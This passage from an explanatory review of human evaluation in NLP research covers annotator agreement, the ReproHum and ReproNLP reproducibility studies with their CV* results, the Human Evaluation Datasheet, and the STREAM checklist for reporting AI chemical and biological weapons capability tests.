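| Multiple choice, several answers | 53% agreement, kappa 0.46 | (included above) |

The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the verbal labels don't clarify it. A kappa of 0.52 is labeled "fair" in Section 4.2 and 0.25 to 0.3 is labeled "moderate" in the sample passage, the reverse of Landis and Koch's usage.

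On either account the coders made a fair number of mistakes, which matter most for the rarer items. If coders missed an item in 10% of the papers that reported it and recorded it in 10% of those that didn't, an item reported by 15% of papers would appear in the results as 22%. After the training, each coder worked through a separate batch of papers, so the main phase produced no new measure of agreement, though one of the lead authors rechecked 105 of the other coders' papers, about 60% of them. The survey's broad conclusion would hold despite errors of this size, but small differences between its percentages mean little.

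### Human evaluation and automated judges over time

The decline in human evaluation that the survey describes is only in its share. The table totals each year's counts across all the conferences, using the language models' classification.

| Year | Papers on longer generated text | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

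The number of papers with human evaluation rose by about half in 2025, while the number of papers on generated text more than doubled. The share of all conference papers with human evaluation stayed at about a fifth.

Automated judges probably account for some of the gap, as half of the 284 papers used one. Mei and colleagues also report that researchers increasingly use human judgments to check automated ones. At the EMNLP conference, people and a model judged the same qualities in 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. A language model also produced these labels, and it matched the human coders on this question only 76% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence of any trend.

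Papers that used people to check an automated judge did not clearly report more about those people than other papers did. This information matters because errors in the human labels carry over into every later use of the judge.

### Video papers and an older complaint

Researchers who generate video seem to have similar habits. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment on training video annotators, also reviewed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automatic measures. Among the other 45, eight (18%, close to the 22% for text) trained annotators recruited through their own laboratories, and two used agreement between annotators as a quality check. Elsewhere the paper says that ten studies gave training. The additional two may have trained crowd workers, but the paper doesn't say so.

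Ten of the video papers measured only which video people preferred overall, while others used up to 16 separate criteria. Nine gave details of the annotation interface, and none shared its code. Many collected judgments on fewer than 100 videos per model.

The variety of criteria is an old problem. In a 2020 review of 165 papers from twenty years of research on generated text, David Howcroft and colleagues found more than 200 terms for the qualities that people had rated, often without a definition. If one team uses "fluency" to mean correct grammar and another uses it to mean pleasant style, their scores aren't comparable, however well each team trained its annotators. The survey of 2024 and 2025 papers suggests that this hasn't changed much. Nearly every paper named the qualities it measured, but only about a quarter cited earlier work to justify the choice.

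### How many evaluations anyone can repeat

ReproHum, a British-led project with more than 20 partner laboratories, set out to repeat published human evaluations and find out which kinds give the same result twice. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it was to find evaluations that could be repeated. It distinguishes repeatable experiments, which others can run again with the same design, from reproducible ones, which also give the same result.

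They searched two leading publications for papers from 2018 to 2022 and wrote to the authors up to three times.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search terms | 177 |
| Reported a new human evaluation that was practical to repeat | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors could supply the missing information | 20 |
| Every detail of at least one experiment was known | 15 |

Published information alone was enough to repeat the evaluation for about 5% of the 116 papers. With the authors' help, the figure rose to 17%, which the paper rounds up to 20%. Most of the other evaluations could not be repeated because authors never replied, which happened for 71 papers. For another 16, authors replied but could not send the outputs that annotators had judged or the form that annotators had filled in.

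The project also recorded which details of each experiment it could establish. It reported one set of figures for a random sample of papers, using only published information, and another for the papers whose authors helped.

| Detail | Known from published information (26 experiments) | Known with authors' help (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Number of annotators | 14 | 23 |
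| Whether annotators saw definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Whether they received detailed instructions | 3 | 23 |
| Whether they did a practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Whether they had a training session | 1 | 24 |

The last row shows that papers hardly ever make clear whether annotators were trained, though their authors can usually say. This seriously limits all surveys of training. "Known" includes knowing that there was no training, so the table doesn't show how many teams trained their annotators. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, some of the teams behind the 78% of papers without a quality procedure may well have trained their annotators and not reported it.

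Authors' replies also showed that the "expert annotators" in some papers were graduate students or colleagues. This is a reason for caution about the high share of domain experts that recent papers report.

A well-documented experiment could still be badly run. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported flaws in all but one of the experiments they had chosen to repeat. After further checks, Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reported flaws in every paper whose experiments the project had repeated. The flaws included scripts that loaded the wrong system's outputs, participants excluded without a rule, and published numbers that didn't match the data. Thomson, Reiter and Belz don't name the researchers responsible, partly because such mistakes probably happen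 to everyone at some point.

Because of these problems, the project dropped its plan to copy each experiment exactly. It fixed the flaws and filled the gaps with a standard solution, then had two laboratories run the same corrected version. The organisers came to think that exact copying was the wrong aim, because a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences in procedure.

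### What the repeats found

According to *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, none of the early repeats of whole experiments (up to 2022) ranked the systems in the same order as the original, though the order did match on three individual criteria.

Later repeats appeared in ReproNLP, a yearly exercise in which laboratories rerun chosen evaluations and publish the results together. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the fifth and probably last edition, which contained eight repeats of six experiments, each limited to a single criterion.

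The organisers compared scores using CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two runs, it is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average, after shifting the scale to start at zero. For example, a readability score of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5 became 3.85 in the repeat. Subtracting 1 from each gives 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so CV* is 26. The organisers call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor.

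| What annotators judged | Annotators per run | CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which summaries were most and least informative | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | 120 in each repeat | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
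| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | 34 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether a definition contained an error | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

Five of the eight repeats therefore put all the systems in the original order. The earlier repeats had to match on several criteria at once, which is harder, so this result may not be an improvement.

The last row is the most instructive for anyone who relies on agreement between annotators. In both the original evaluation and the repeat, two people looked for factual errors in several hundred definitions of scientific terms written by three systems. Both original annotators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the clear ranking had disappeared. Yet agreement within each pair was similar: based on the published percentages, the original annotators gave the same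 verdict on about 80% of definitions and the new ones on about 76%. Each pair seems to have had a fairly consistent idea of what counts as an error, but the idea differed between pairs. A rule on whether a vague or incomplete definition counts as an error might have made their results more similar.

When human results conflicted, the organisers also gave the task to language models. On the definitions, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original evaluation. The organisers conclude that the original is more likely to be right, but add that the new annotators may have been an unusual pair rather than careless. I would put limited weight on this check, because models can make the same mistakes as people.

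In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an earlier evaluation by having people rank three explanations of fact-checking verdicts for each of 40 inputs. Their results supported the original paper's main conclusions. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), researchers repeated an evaluation of the fluency of generated text. They also tried a broader group of people, asked the same people again later and changed the definition of fluency. They concluded that the original evaluation had collected too few ratings and that the task itself may have been ambiguous.

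### Which evaluations gave similar results twice

The 2025 report also pools the repeats from 2023 onwards. Larger panels generally gave more consistent results. Of the 14 evaluations with at least seven annotators, 13 had a CV* below 23, as one would expect if much of the uncertainty comes from having few annotators. The exception, with a CV* of 85, had more than a hundred annotators, who counted the facts in a text that contradicted the data. The worst result, 150, also came from a counting task, with only two annotators.

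Results also tended to be closer in evaluations with fewer answer options. Of the nine evaluations with a CV* below 11, seven offered at most three options. (The report's text gives the total as eight, but its table lists nine.) CV* averaged 16 when annotators compared outputs with each other and 23 when they rated them one at a time.

Some of that last difference may come from the measure. CV* divides the variation in scores by their average distance from the bottom of the scale, so the same variation gives a higher CV* near the bottom. In the comparison of two summaries, annotators gave the better one a 1 and the other a 2. One system averaged 1.38, 1.27 and 1.49 in the three runs, which gives a CV* of 35. If a 2 had meant "better", the same judgments would have given 22. The two evaluations with the lowest values in 2025 used scales from −1 to 1 and from −100 to 100, on which an average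 system scores about zero, far from the bottom. Their results were stable, since every pair of systems stayed in the same order when the evaluations were repeated, but their CV* values exaggerate the contrast with the others.

Annotator training is not one of the six properties in the pooled table, so we can't tell from the repeats whether evaluations with trained annotators are easier to reproduce. The repeats also leave out the evaluations for which training costs most, because ReproHum excluded experiments that would have cost over $2,000 or needed highly specialised experts such as doctors. Its results therefore don't transfer easily to a project like *GDPval*.

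### Datasheets, automation and reporting standards

The simplest remedy is to report more detail. The sample passage by Mei and colleagues covers, in one paragraph, the annotators' number and background, their training, their agreement and where to find the guidelines. It also gives conflicting kappas, which shows that a template doesn't prevent mistakes.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet, first published in 2022 and now in version 3.0 (2025), is more thorough. It is a standard form on which researchers record the details of an evaluation, such as the number of annotators and the answers they could choose from. To address the confusion over criteria, researchers also classify each criterion by whether it concerns correctness, goodness or some other feature; whether it applies to an output's form, its content or both; and whether annotators judge the output by itself, against its input or against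 an outside source. For the rail company, "states the right deadline" would be a matter of correctness and content, judged against the company's records. Another team that called this criterion "accuracy" could still recognise it as the same one.

The clearest evidence that people use the datasheet comes from ReproHum, its creators' own programme. ReproHum's common procedure requires laboratories to complete a datasheet before they repeat an experiment, and then to run the experiment exactly as the datasheet describes. Completing the datasheet first is useful for any team because it can expose decisions that nobody has made yet.

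In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) argue that many mistakes in running an experiment happen because people carry out the steps by hand, and they propose automating as much of the process as is practical. A program that always loads the right outputs and applies the same exclusion rule would prevent some of the flaws that ReproHum found, but it would not detect that two annotators understand "error" differently.

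AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and publish the results in reports on new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for such reports. If people grade the model's answers, the report should describe who they were, ideally including their number, qualifications and training, as well as how they graded and how far they agreed. If a model does the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or another automated grader. Companies can withhold dangerous details from the public if an independent body sees them and confirms in the report that it has done so.

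STREAM was new when the paper appeared, so the paper can't show whether companies will follow it. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every requirement even if its graders were poorly trained and barely agreed, as long as it reported this. Readers would still benefit, because they could then discount the result.

Experience with earlier checklists gives some reason to doubt that a new one would be widely adopted. Computational linguistics conferences already ask authors to complete a checklist, but Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check the answers. In their data, papers reported the details of human evaluations about as often in 2025 as in 2023.
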